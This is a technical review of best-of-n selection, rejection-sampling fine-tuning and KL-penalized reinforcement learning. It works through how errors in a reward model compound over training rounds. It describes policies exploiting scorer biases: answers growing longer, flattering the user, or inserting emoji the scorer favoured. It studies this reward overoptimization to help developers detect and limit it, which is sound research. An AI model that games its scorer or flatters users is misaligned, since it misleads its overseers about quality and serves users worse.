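*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how hard to select on each prompt, based on an estimate of how many answers score near the maximum. Its analysis favours best-of-n when high scores are rare and more cautious selection when the distribution is "heavy-tailed". Kwa and colleagues use that term differently. Here, scores can't exceed 1, and a heavy tail means that many answers score close to 1. Picking the top answer then adds little to the score, and small errors can easily decide which answer wins. The method makes its estimate from the sampled scores, and it improved on fixed rules over a range of mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests.

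Sriraman and Block propose a simpler change, which is to draw $n$ answers and pick one at random from the top $1/M$ of them instead of keeping the top one. With $M=10$ and 1,000 answers, the rule picks from the best 100. The selection pressure depends on $M$ alone, so the guarantee no longer weakens as $n$ grows. In the glitch example, a sample of 1,000 contains about one glitched answer. This rule would return a glitched answer about 1% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-n. The developer still has to choose $M$, and the best choice depends on how often the scorer is wrong, which the developer can't learn from its scores.

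## What fine-tuning on selected answers keeps, and what repeating it adds

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's weights, so its effect ends when the developer stops selecting answers. Fine-tuning on the selected answers makes that effect last. It also changes the mix of errors, because a model that imitates thousands of these answers learns mostly what they have in common.

### The loop and its variants

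*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) sets out rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a loop. Starting from a policy $\pi_0$, each round $t$ has three steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample $n$ answers to each from $\pi_t$.
2. Score the answers with the reward model and keep the top one, $\hat y$, for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune $\pi_t$ on the kept answers by raising the average of $\log\pi(\hat y\mid x)$. The result is $\pi_{t+1}$.

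The loop ends when the average reward stops rising. Dong and colleagues ran it on LLaMA-7B, an early Meta language model, with 2,048 prompts per round. The loop took 10 to 18 rounds, with $n$ between 8 and 32.

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) keep every answer that scores above a threshold, instead of only the best one per prompt. In their machine translation experiments, the policy writes many translations of each source sentence in a "Grow" step. In the "Improve" steps, they fine-tune the policy on the translations that score above the threshold, raise the threshold, and fine-tune again on the smaller set that remains. Sampling takes the most compute, so several Improve steps reuse one batch of samples. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) applies a simpler version to mathematics and code, with one Improve step per Grow step and a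 score of either 0 or 1.

The variants also differ in whose answers they train on. RAFT and ReST both sample from the latest policy. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) report that this needs far fewer samples than sampling from the starting checkpoint every time. ReST also keeps the original human translations in the training data to stop the policy from drifting too far. The Llama 2 team put the best-scoring answers from all earlier rounds back into the pool after its model got worse at rhyming. Another model can also write the answers. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter model on LLaMA-7B's selected answers, its average reward rose from −1.23 to 0.74, compared with 0.21 when it learned from its own.

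### Which errors survive the training step

Each kept answer pushes the weights in the direction that would make that answer more probable. With $N$ kept answers, the overall push is the average

$$g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\log\pi(\hat y_i\mid x_i).$$

If the selected answers share a feature, their updates toward it point in the same direction, so the average update is as large as a single one. Updates toward unrelated flaws point in different directions, and their average shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of prompts. With 2,048 prompts, that average is about 1/45 the size of a single update.

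In this example, the favoured feature is length, which has no effect on quality. The policy's answers average 150 words with a standard deviation of 50. The scorer adds half a point for each standard deviation of extra length and makes an idiosyncratic error on each answer. The true reward and this error are independent and normal, each with variance 1. The score then has a standard deviation of 1.5, and best-of-10 raises the parts of the score as follows.

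| Part of the score | Rise among the winners | Rise in the trained model's answers to new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Bonus for length | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Idiosyncratic error | 1.03 | 0 |
| Total | 2.31 | 1.28 |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that the model learns exactly what the winners share. Under that assumption, training removes four-fifths of the error, but the model carries the remaining fifth over to new prompts. The winners averaged 176 words, and the trained model now averages 176 words on prompts the scorer has never been run on.

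The table overstates how much of the true reward fine-tuning keeps, because part of that reward is also specific to single answers. If an answer was selected because the policy happened to recall the right date, imitating it will not help with other dates. The idiosyncratic error vanishes only on new prompts. A model can memorize an overrated answer to a prompt that recurs, which is more likely in ReST, where each Grow step reuses the same source sentences. Dong and colleagues used at most 36,864 prompts per run out of 82,147, so most prompts probably appeared no more than once.

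Dong and colleagues observed both idiosyncratic and systematic errors. In one test they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. The noise was large, since the whole run raised the average reward by only about 1.5, but training with $n=32$ remained stable. It also remained stable when they shifted the noise up or down on a fifth of the prompts or answers. However, noise drawn separately for each answer is the purest form of idiosyncratic error. A real reward model probably makes similar mistakes on similar answers, and those would cancel less completely. An earlier reward model systematically favored emoji and the "#" sign by mistake, and the policy soon began inserting them at random in its answers. The researchers noticed because the selected data was losing diversity, and they fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected answers.

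Average answer length changed little in these runs, from 145 at the start to between 141 and 161 at the end, depending on the settings. PPO with the same reward model shortened the answers to between 125 and 128. The training method evidently affects length too, so a change in length alone is not enough evidence of what the scorer favours.

There is a theorem on how far cancellation can go. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) consider a generator that labels examples as one of two classes and gets a share $p$ of them wrong. A selector keeps correct labels with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$, independently for each example, and a linear classifier learns from what is left. With unlimited data, the classifier matches the best possible one if

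$$p<\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and gets everything backwards if $p$ is larger. The condition just means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones among those kept. A selector that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones can therefore rescue data in which up to 75% of the labels are wrong.

That is a strong result for a mediocre selector, but it depends on correct answers outnumbering wrong ones wherever the selector makes mistakes. A language model can learn different rules for different kinds of question, so it can learn the selector's mistakes on one kind if they are the majority there, even if they are a minority overall. A more capable model is also not always a better selector. Feng and colleagues found that selecting Llama 2's news summaries with Llama 3 gave worse results than letting Llama 2 select its own.

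Errors that look unrelated can also teach the same behavior. A model that guesses will sometimes be right, and a filter that checks only the outcome keeps the lucky guesses. These answer different questions, but they all demonstrate guessing. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), which trains models that can either answer or search for information, changes ReST to address this. The modified method first finds sequences of actions that reliably earn good rewards, then picks the best example of such a sequence.

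### Why repeated rounds multiply

Now suppose that fine-tuning works perfectly, so the new policy writes each answer exactly as often as best-of-n would have selected it. If an answer from the old policy scores at most $s$ with probability $F(s)$, then one from the new policy does so with probability $F(s)^n$. Taking the best of $m$ answers from the new policy gives

$$\big(F(s)^n\big)^m=F(s)^{nm},$$

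which is best-of-$nm$ from the old policy. Selection looks only at the score, so answers with the same score keep their relative frequencies, and the two procedures agree on whole answers as well as on scores. Hence $k$ rounds of best-of-$n$ equal one round of best-of-$n^k$. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) use this rule in *BOND*, a method from Google DeepMind that trains a policy to imitate best-of-n and builds up strong selection from repeated rounds with $n$ as small as 2.

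The earlier example shows how this affects a systematic error. In that example, 20% of the answers flatter the user, and flattery earns one extra point.

| Rounds of best-of-10 | Equivalent single round | Answers sampled per prompt, in rounds / at once | KL divergence from the start (nats) | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-10 | 10 / 10 | 1.40 | 50% |
| 2 | best-of-100 | 20 / 100 | 3.62 | 74% |
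| 3 | best-of-1,000 | 30 / 1,000 | 5.91 | 86% |

Three rounds of best-of-10, each sampling from the latest model, select about as strongly as one round of best-of-1,000 but use only 30 answers per prompt. Few developers would generate 1,000 answers to every prompt, but 30 is practical, so a pipeline can reach very strong selection without anyone choosing a large $n$. Each extra round adds about $\log n$ nats of KL divergence and multiplies the upper limit on a rare defect's frequency by $n$. If a defect appears in one answer in 10,000, one round of best-of-10 can raise its frequency to at most 0.1%, and three rounds can raise it to at most 10%.

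The rule also applies to selection after training. A developer who fine-tunes on best-of-10 winners and then serves users the best of 10 answers is applying best-of-100. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes training a policy specifically for this later best-of-n selection, so that it learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones.

The effect of a fixed threshold does not multiply in this way. If the new policy writes only answers that score above 0.8, filtering its output at 0.8 again removes nothing. Likewise, once a policy perfectly imitates solutions that pass a set of tests, filtering with those tests has no further effect, whether the solutions are correct or merely pass. ReST raises its threshold so that filtering continues to remove answers. Best-of-n needs no such adjustment, because some answer always ranks first.

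### What imperfect imitation changes

Real fine-tuning falls well short of what the rule predicts. In one of Dong and colleagues' settings, about 15 rounds of best-of-8 should have matched picking the best of some 35 trillion answers. The final policy averaged a reward of 2.14, less than the 2.48 from one round of best-of-8 on the starting model. The two figures may reflect different prompts and sampling settings, but those differences could not explain the gap between choosing from 8 answers and choosing from 35 trillion.

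Part of the shortfall is expected from the length example. Much of a winning answer's score is luck on one prompt, in the quality of the answer or in the scoring, and does not carry over to the next prompt. Exact imitation would copy idiosyncratic errors prompt by prompt and compound them along with everything else. Ordinary training loses most of them, so the multiplication applies mainly to features that answers share, including systematic errors.

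Another part comes from the training objective. Fine-tuning on winners minimizes the KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution to the policy, which heavily penalizes the policy for making any winner very improbable. The policy therefore tends to spread its probability widely enough to cover all the winners, including over some answers that best-of-n would rarely select. When Sessa and colleagues compared objectives on news summaries with $n=8$, fine-tuning on winners alone raised the reward ranking of the policy's answers less than objectives that also penalized answers best-of-n would avoid.

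The composition rule also gives an estimate of how much selection a training run has built into the model. Gulcehre and colleagues found that fewer than 10 samples from their best ReST model gave the same average reward as the best of 200 from the supervised model, so training was equivalent to drawing at least 20 times as many samples. With 200 samples from a model trained with three Improve steps, the score reached its maximum of 1, higher than that of the human reference translations. Human raters preferred ReST's translations to the supervised model's, so some of the gain was real. But once every translation gets the maximum score, the scorer can no longer separate better translations from worse ones.

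Loose imitation can, however, prolong the drift. Under exact imitation, the answers become more alike each round, so selection shifts the average less each time. In the length example, the average would go from 150 words to 176, then 192, then 204. If training left the spread of answers unchanged, each round would add about 26 words, and the average would reach 227 after the third.

Repetition also does damage that doesn't depend on scorer error. Lin and colleagues ran the loop on a 3-billion-parameter model and tested abilities that the reward model did not measure. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. Forgetting alone could explain these losses, as with Llama 2's rhymes.

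### Where repeated selection leads

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) work out the limit of the loop for a softer kind of selection. Out of $K$ samples, each has a chance of being chosen proportional to $e^{r}$, so the highest-scoring answer is the likeliest choice but not a certain one. The next model learns the distribution of chosen samples exactly, and the reward function stays the same throughout. If no answer scores above $r_*$, and the starting model has some chance of scoring arbitrarily close to it, then

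$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

So the average of $e^r$ rises in every round as long as scores differ. Since it can't exceed $e^{r_*}$, the gains must shrink to zero, and so must the variance that produces them. In the limit, only answers with the top score remain.

Suppose half of the answers flatter the user, and flattering answers score 1 while all others score 0. With $K=4$, the bound guarantees that the share of flattering answers rises to at least 62% after one round, and the exact figure is 68%. Repeating the round drives the share toward 100%, although different kinds of flattery with the same score would keep their relative shares.

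The theorem says nothing about whether the top-scoring answers are good, because $r$ is whatever does the selecting. For large $K$, one round multiplies each answer's probability by $e^r$ and renormalizes, so the change in the average true reward $v$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[v]-\mathbb{E}_t[v]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(v,\,e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}]}.$$

The true reward rises if, among the current policy's answers, better ones tend to score higher. This covariance between score and true reward can change sign as the policy changes. Suppose extra detail helps users up to 200 words and then starts to annoy them, while the scorer always gives more detailed answers higher scores. As long as most answers are shorter than 200 words, higher-scoring answers tend to be better for users, and each round improves the policy. Once most answers are longer than that, further rounds with the same scorer make the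 policy worse.

Wei and Zhang (2025) make a similar point in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, where a company pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform, so a wrong reward determines a fraction of the selections. The expected true reward (here, the average of $e^r$ for honest users) is guaranteed to keep rising if the wrong reward correlates positively with the true one or is unrelated to it. If the correlation is negative, the guarantee disappears, and adding real data does not restore it.

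Real data does limit how far the policy can travel. Suppose each round trains on a mixture in which a share $a$ of the examples are curated and the rest come from a fixed reference distribution. One round of selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most $K$. If no answer is currently more than $c$ times as likely as in the reference, then after another round none is more than $(1-a)+aKc$ times as likely. When $aK<1$, these factors never exceed

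$$c=\frac{1-a}{1-aK},$$

however many rounds follow. This is Ferbach and colleagues' bound in different notation, and the argument holds for best-of-n as well. With $K=4$ and one curated example in six, no answer ever becomes more than 2.5 times as likely, and the KL divergence stays below 0.92 nats. But the bound requires fewer than one curated example in $K$, so it gives no protection to a pipeline that trains mostly on its own winners.

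Mixing real data with curated data may help even outside the range the proof covers. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on small images from ten classes, using a classifier's confidence as the reward. The reward didn't explicitly favor any class, but classifiers are more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal over ten rounds. When the researchers used two real images for every curated one in the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose before levelling off.

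A developer can also mix in the reference policy. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated best-of-n without mixing eventually puts all the probability on the top-scoring answers. If each round instead multiplies suitable powers of the best-of-n policy, the current policy and the reference policy, the policy converges to a compromise between beating its own answers and staying close to the reference. The proof assumes that each round imitates its target distribution exactly and that the reference policy gives every answer some probability.

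### When the verifier has a bias

Curating with a flawed scorer can also help when a model has random errors from training on little data. A scorer with outside knowledge can reduce those errors even if that knowledge is slightly wrong. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this tradeoff in linear regression. The real data follow $y=x^\top\theta^\star+\text{noise}$, and a small set of them gives the first estimate of $\theta^\star$. In each round, the current estimate generates new data, a verifier accepts or rejects each point, and the next estimate uses only the accepted points.

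The verifier has its own idea of the answer, $\theta_c$, which the paper calls its "knowledge center". It accepts a point if $y$ is close enough to $x^\top\theta_c$. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the verifier's bias. Since the accepted points lie nearer to the verifier's own line, each round pulls the estimate toward $\theta_c$. Let $D_k$ be the average squared distance between $\theta_c$ and the estimate after $k$ rounds. Yi and colleagues prove that, for some $\rho<1$,

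$$D_k\le\rho^{2k}D_0+S_k.$$

The first term is what remains of the starting distance. The second, $S_k$, is noise from the synthetic data. It increases with the number of parameters and the noisiness of the data, and it disappears if the number of accepted points per round grows without limit. The estimate then converges to $\theta_c$, whatever the true value is. A stricter verifier makes it converge faster, but still to $\theta_c$.

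In a one-parameter version, suppose the first estimate is unbiased with a variance of 1 and each round closes 20% of the gap to $\theta_c$. If we ignore the noise from synthetic data, the mean squared error after $k$ rounds is $0.8^{2k}+(1-0.8^k)^2b^2$, where $b$ is the verifier's bias.

| Rounds | $b=0$ | $b=0.5$ | $b=1.5$ | $b=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
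| 2 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 1.59 | 6.26 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 9.00 |

With an unbiased verifier, the error keeps falling to zero. With a bias of 0.5, it falls quickly, reaches a minimum and then rises slowly, but ends far below where it started. With a bias of 1.5, the early rounds reduce the error, but later rounds raise it above where it started. With a bias of 3, even the first round brings no gain. Early rounds can help because the random error shrinks at once, while the bias enters as a square and is tiny until the estimate has moved more than a little. After one round, the results for the unbiased verifier and for biases of 0.5 and 1.5 look much alike, so early success is a poor guide to where the loop will end.

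Yi and colleagues found the same pattern in an image generator that started from 500 pictures of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds with a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's best score on a standard measure of distance from real pictures was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. Verifiers trained on fewer images led to an early plateau or a decline. The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, and it improved and then levelled off. But the verifier ranked those summaries by their overlap with a human-written reference, so the test could not show how a biased scorer affects a language model.

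The theorem applies only partly to reward models. Yi and colleagues' verifier rejects answers that overshoot its center as readily as those that fall short, so the center is a stable stopping point. A reward model that favours length has no such center unless the reward for length levels off. Without one, best-of-n keeps selecting longer answers for as long as the policy can write them.

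## How reinforcement learning with the same scorer adds to the first stage

A policy fine-tuned on the answers a scorer rated highest already tends to produce whatever that scorer overrates. Reinforcement learning that starts from this policy and uses the same scorer pushes it further in that direction. How much further depends mostly on which model the KL penalty uses as its reference and on how long the run lasts.

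### The policy that KL-penalized training aims for

Take a single prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. The KL-penalized objective is then

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

The denominator on the right does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ turns it into a policy,

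$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximizes the objective. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this result as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to an agent's whole sequence of steps. Korbak and colleagues also point out that without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if the reward were perfect.

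The optimal policy depends only on differences between scores, which Bradley-Terry training determines. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the policy, because $Z$ absorbs it. With $\beta=0.5$, scoring one point higher than another answer multiplies an answer's odds against it by $e^2$, or about 7.4. In the rest of this section, $\lambda=1/\beta$ is called the *strength*, because it measures how strongly training optimizes the score.

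### Best-of-n as an approximate reweighting

Best-of-n also reweights the policy by score. It multiplies an answer's probability by $nu^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the answer's score quantile, from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning is meant to multiply it by $e^{\lambda r}/Z$, where $r$ is the score. Both factors rise with the score, but the best-of-n factor is at most $n$, while the exponential factor is bounded only if the scores are.

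*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows when best-of-$n$ selection and exponential reweighting match exactly. Scores must have a ceiling $b$, and the probability $u$ of scoring at most $s$ must equal $e^{\lambda(s-b)/(n-1)}$ for every $s$ below $b$. The best-of-$n$ weight $nu^{n-1}$ then equals $n\,e^{\lambda(s-b)}$, which is an exponential reweighting of strength $\lambda$.

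Reward model scores may not follow this distribution, but the match is also fairly close when they are normally distributed. At the same KL divergence from the original policy, best-of-10 achieves 92% of the optimal reweighting's score increase, and best-of-100 achieves 93%. The best-of-n policy differs from the optimally reweighted one by 0.23 nats for n = 10 and 0.49 nats for n = 100.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit theorem for a model that draws each of $m$ tokens independently and a reward that is a sum over tokens. If $n=e^{m\delta}$ and reinforcement learning may move the policy by at most $m\delta$ nats, the KL divergence between the two resulting policies, divided by $m$, goes to zero as answers get longer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to models in which each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier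 ones and the reward is a sum of local scores.

No developer works under the theorem's conditions. For a 300-token answer at only 0.05 nats per token, the theorem requires about 3.3 million samples. It also assumes that the reward adds up local scores, whereas a reward model judges the whole answer. The numerical checks by Yang and colleagues are more encouraging. With randomly generated models and rewards and more than 1,000 possible outputs, the two policies never differed by more than 0.01 nats for any $n$ up to 1,000.

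In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward in real training rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They suggested that the policy was changing much as it would under rejection sampling from the starting model. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, exponential reweighting gives exactly this square-root relation, raising the average score by $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

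### Why the strengths add

Suppose the first stage reweights the original policy $\pi_0$ with strength $\lambda_1$ to give $\pi_1$. Reinforcement learning then uses $\pi_1$ as its reference policy and has strength $\lambda_2$. At convergence,

$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_1\,e^{\lambda_2 r}\;\propto\;\pi_0\,e^{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)r}.$$

Yang and colleagues state as a lemma that two stages using the same scorer are equivalent to one stage whose strength is the sum of theirs. Under the Bayesian interpretation, the developer has updated twice on the same evidence.

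Softer selection, which picks an answer with probability proportional to $e^r$, follows the same rule. Ferbach and colleagues show that with many samples per prompt, $t$ rounds of it are equivalent to one run of KL-penalized reinforcement learning with $\beta=1/t$. Five rounds followed by reinforcement learning with $\beta=0.5$ therefore have a total strength of $5 + 1/0.5 = 7$. In *GIFT*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) use this identity to split a chosen total strength between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

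If the two stages use different scorers, $r_1=v+e_1$ and $r_2=v+e_2$, the result is

$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_0\,\exp\big[(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)\,v+\lambda_1e_1+\lambda_2e_2\big].$$

With different scorers, the two stages optimize the true reward $v$ with their combined strength, but each scorer's error only with the strength of its own stage. With one scorer, its error also gets the combined strength. The balance between true reward and error is then the same as after one stage, so a second stage with the same scorer is not necessarily harmful. In the best-of-n example where error and quality were independent and normal, stronger optimization always improved the answers. Stronger optimization does harm only if the damage from the error grows faster than the benefit.

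### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers. Each answer has a quality $q$ and a feature $b$, such as length or an agreeable tone. $q$ and $b$ are independent standard normal variables across the original policy's answers. The scorer gives $q+b$, but the true reward is $q-b^2/4$, so the feature does almost no harm in small amounts but a lot of harm in large ones.

Multiplying a standard normal density by $e^{\lambda q}$ moves its average to $\lambda$ and leaves its spread alone. Training of strength $\lambda$ therefore moves the averages of both $q$ and $b$ from 0 to $\lambda$. The average of $b^2$ rises from 1 to $1+\lambda^2$, so the gain in true reward is

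$$\lambda-\frac{\lambda^2}{4}.$$

The largest gain is 1, at $\lambda=2$. Suppose both stages have this strength. The table compares a second stage that reuses the scorer with one whose scorer gives $q+c$, where $c$ is an unrelated feature that reduces the gain by $c^2/4$.

| Training, each stage of strength 2 | Average $q$ | Average $b$ | Average $c$ | Gain in true reward | KL from original policy (nats) |
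|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, scored by $q+b$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Two stages, both scored by $q+b$ | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Two stages, scored by $q+b$, then $q+c$ | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

When the same scorer does both jobs, the second stage adds 2 points of quality but raises the feature's harm from 1 to 4, so the net gain over both stages is $4-4=0$. The score doesn't show this loss, since it rises by 4 points in each stage. With the unrelated scorer, quality rises just as much, but each feature does only 1 point of harm, so the net gain is $4-1-1=2$.

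The result depends on how much harm the feature does. If the harm were only $b^2/16$, the best strength would be 8, and two stages of strength 2 would gain 3 with the same scorer and 3.5 with the unrelated one, so the second stage would help in both cases. Compounding does the most damage when the first stage has already achieved most of the improvement that the scorer can safely deliver.

This example assumes that the first stage leaves the answers as varied as before. Fine-tuning that imitates the winners loosely may come close to this, but exact imitation of best-of-n does not. Keeping the best of 147 answers also produces a KL divergence of 4 nats, but it reduces the variance of the score to about a sixth. A second stage of strength 2 then raises the average of $b$ to about 2.4 instead of 4, and the gain in true reward falls from 1.10 to 1.01 instead of disappearing. So the example describes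 something close to the worst case, in which training shifts the average answer without making the answers more alike.

### What the KL reading hides

Developers usually track the KL divergence from the model at the start of the current run. In the example, this divergence is 4 nats for each stage, whichever scorer the second stage uses, so a developer cannot use it to tell the pipeline that gained 2 points from the one that gained nothing.

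With one scorer, the total KL divergence from the original policy is 16 nats, twice the sum of the two readings. For normal variables with unchanged spread, KL divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts, so moving twice as far in the same direction quadruples it. The square roots of the two readings therefore add, giving $2+2=4$, the square root of 16. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, assume the same additivity for successive rounds of reinforcement learning, because KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in their runs.

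With the unrelated scorer, the total is 12 nats, because the stages share only the push toward quality. If the second scorer shared nothing with the first, not even a preference for better answers, the stages would move the policy in perpendicular directions and the total would be 8 nats.

Measuring KL divergence from the original policy requires only keeping the old checkpoint and computing the probability it gives to the current policy's answers. The total shows how far the pipeline has moved the policy, but not whether the change was good, and it is hard to compare across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and that the two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score. For a pipeline with one scorer, the total rise in that score since the original policy is therefore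 a useful second measure.

### How the reference policy decides the outcome

The results so far assume that the penalty measures distance from the fine-tuned model. If it measures distance from the original policy instead, the optimum is $\pi_0e^{\lambda_2r}/Z$, which does not depend on $\pi_1$. In the example, the converged policy has a total strength of 2 and a gain of 1, whatever the first stage did. If the first stage also had strength 2, the policy starts at the optimum, and reinforcement learning cannot improve the objective further.

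A reference policy that mixes $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ gives a result between those from using either one alone. For example, a reference policy proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1}$ keeps half of the first stage's strength, so the total strength is 3 and the gain is 0.75.

The original policy is not always the better reference. If the second stage uses the unrelated scorer and converges with a penalty toward $\pi_0$, it erases the first stage's improvement in quality along with the first scorer's error, so the gain is 1 instead of 2.

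In a pipeline like Llama 2's, the natural choice for the "original" model is the checkpoint trained on human demonstrations but not yet on any selected answers. The penalty then counts all the changes the scorer has caused, but not what the model learned from the demonstrations. A pretrained model that has never seen a demonstration is a poor reference, because the penalty would discourage the policy from following instructions at all.

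A reference that is too narrow causes the opposite problem. Zhao and colleagues treat ordinary fine-tuning as the limit of infinite strength, in which the model puts all its probability on the demonstrated token. A KL penalty toward such a model is infinite for any policy that gives some probability to another token. Real fine-tuning stops well short of this limit, but the closer it gets, the harder it is for reinforcement learning to recover answers that the first stage discarded.

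### Why early stopping breaks the ideal

The protection from an original reference exists only at convergence. To see how it builds up, consider an idealized update in which each small step of size $\eta$ multiplies an answer's probability by

$$\exp\Big(\eta\Big[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big]\Big)$$

and renormalizes. If the policy currently has strength $\lambda$ relative to $\pi_0$, the step changes it to $\lambda+\eta(1-\beta\lambda)$. After many small steps of total size $T$, the strength is

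$$\lambda_T=\lambda_1e^{-\beta T}+\frac{1}{\beta}\big(1-e^{-\beta T}\big).$$

The $\lambda_1$ term is the remaining effect of the first stage. It fades only when $\beta T$ is large, which requires a long run or a heavy penalty. If the fine-tuned model were the reference, the term would not fade.

If $\beta=0.1$ in the example and training stops when a run from the original policy would have reached strength 2, then $e^{-\beta T}=0.8$. A run that starts from the fine-tuned model, with the original policy as the reference, ends at $0.8\times2+2=3.6$, with a gain of 0.36. With the fine-tuned model as the reference, the total is 4 and the gain is zero. The choice of reference determined the outcome at convergence, but here it makes only a modest difference. With $\beta=0.001$ it makes almost none, because the total with the original policy as the reference is 3.996.

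Actual runs look much more like the early-stopped case. Bai and colleagues used $\beta=0.001$ and typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point, and they thought it might be unnecessary. If their scores had been normal with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum would have been 500,000 nats away. The Llama 2 team also stopped its PPO runs early. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says it is common practice to train for only a few epochs (passes through the prompts), because the true reward can start to fall later.

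Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by varying its size. The true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a larger penalty just made training settle earlier, like stopping the run sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes explicit penalties as making little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL threshold. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself, but that version keeps moving too, so the limit slows the drift without capping its total.

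In most pipelines, the stopping point limits how far the policy moves, which in theory is the role of $\beta$. Stopping after a fixed number of steps doesn't account for how far the first stage has already moved the policy. A developer can correct for this by stopping at a set KL divergence from the original policy, so that the first stage's movement counts toward the limit.

Another option is to change what the run maximizes. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, found that subtle changes in $\beta$ drastically altered a policy's movie reviews. They instead rewarded the policy for matching the score of a human demonstration for the same prompt, using the negative squared difference between the two scores. Because the target is fixed, if fine-tuning has already brought an answer to the target score,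 the policy earns no more reward for pushing the score higher. This safeguard would fail if the "demonstrations" were answers the same scorer had selected, because selection would raise the target as well.

### Less variance to learn from

Filtering also changes how fast reinforcement learning proceeds. Under exponential reweighting, the average score rises with strength at a rate equal to the variance of the score among the policy's own answers:

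$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathrm{Var}(r).$$

Reinforcement learning can favour higher-scoring answers only if scores differ. If scores are normally distributed, a policy that exactly imitates best-of-10 selection keeps 34% of their original variance, and one that exactly imitates best-of-100 keeps 18%. The same amount of optimization therefore raises the score less, at least at first, when the policy was trained on filtered data.

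Razin and colleagues prove a related result for gradient-based training of real language models. Raising the average reward by a given amount takes time at least of the order of $\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over training prompts. The result holds for the true reward as well as for the proxy. Reducing the variance to 34% of its original value raises this lower bound by about 43%, though the actual delay could be longer.

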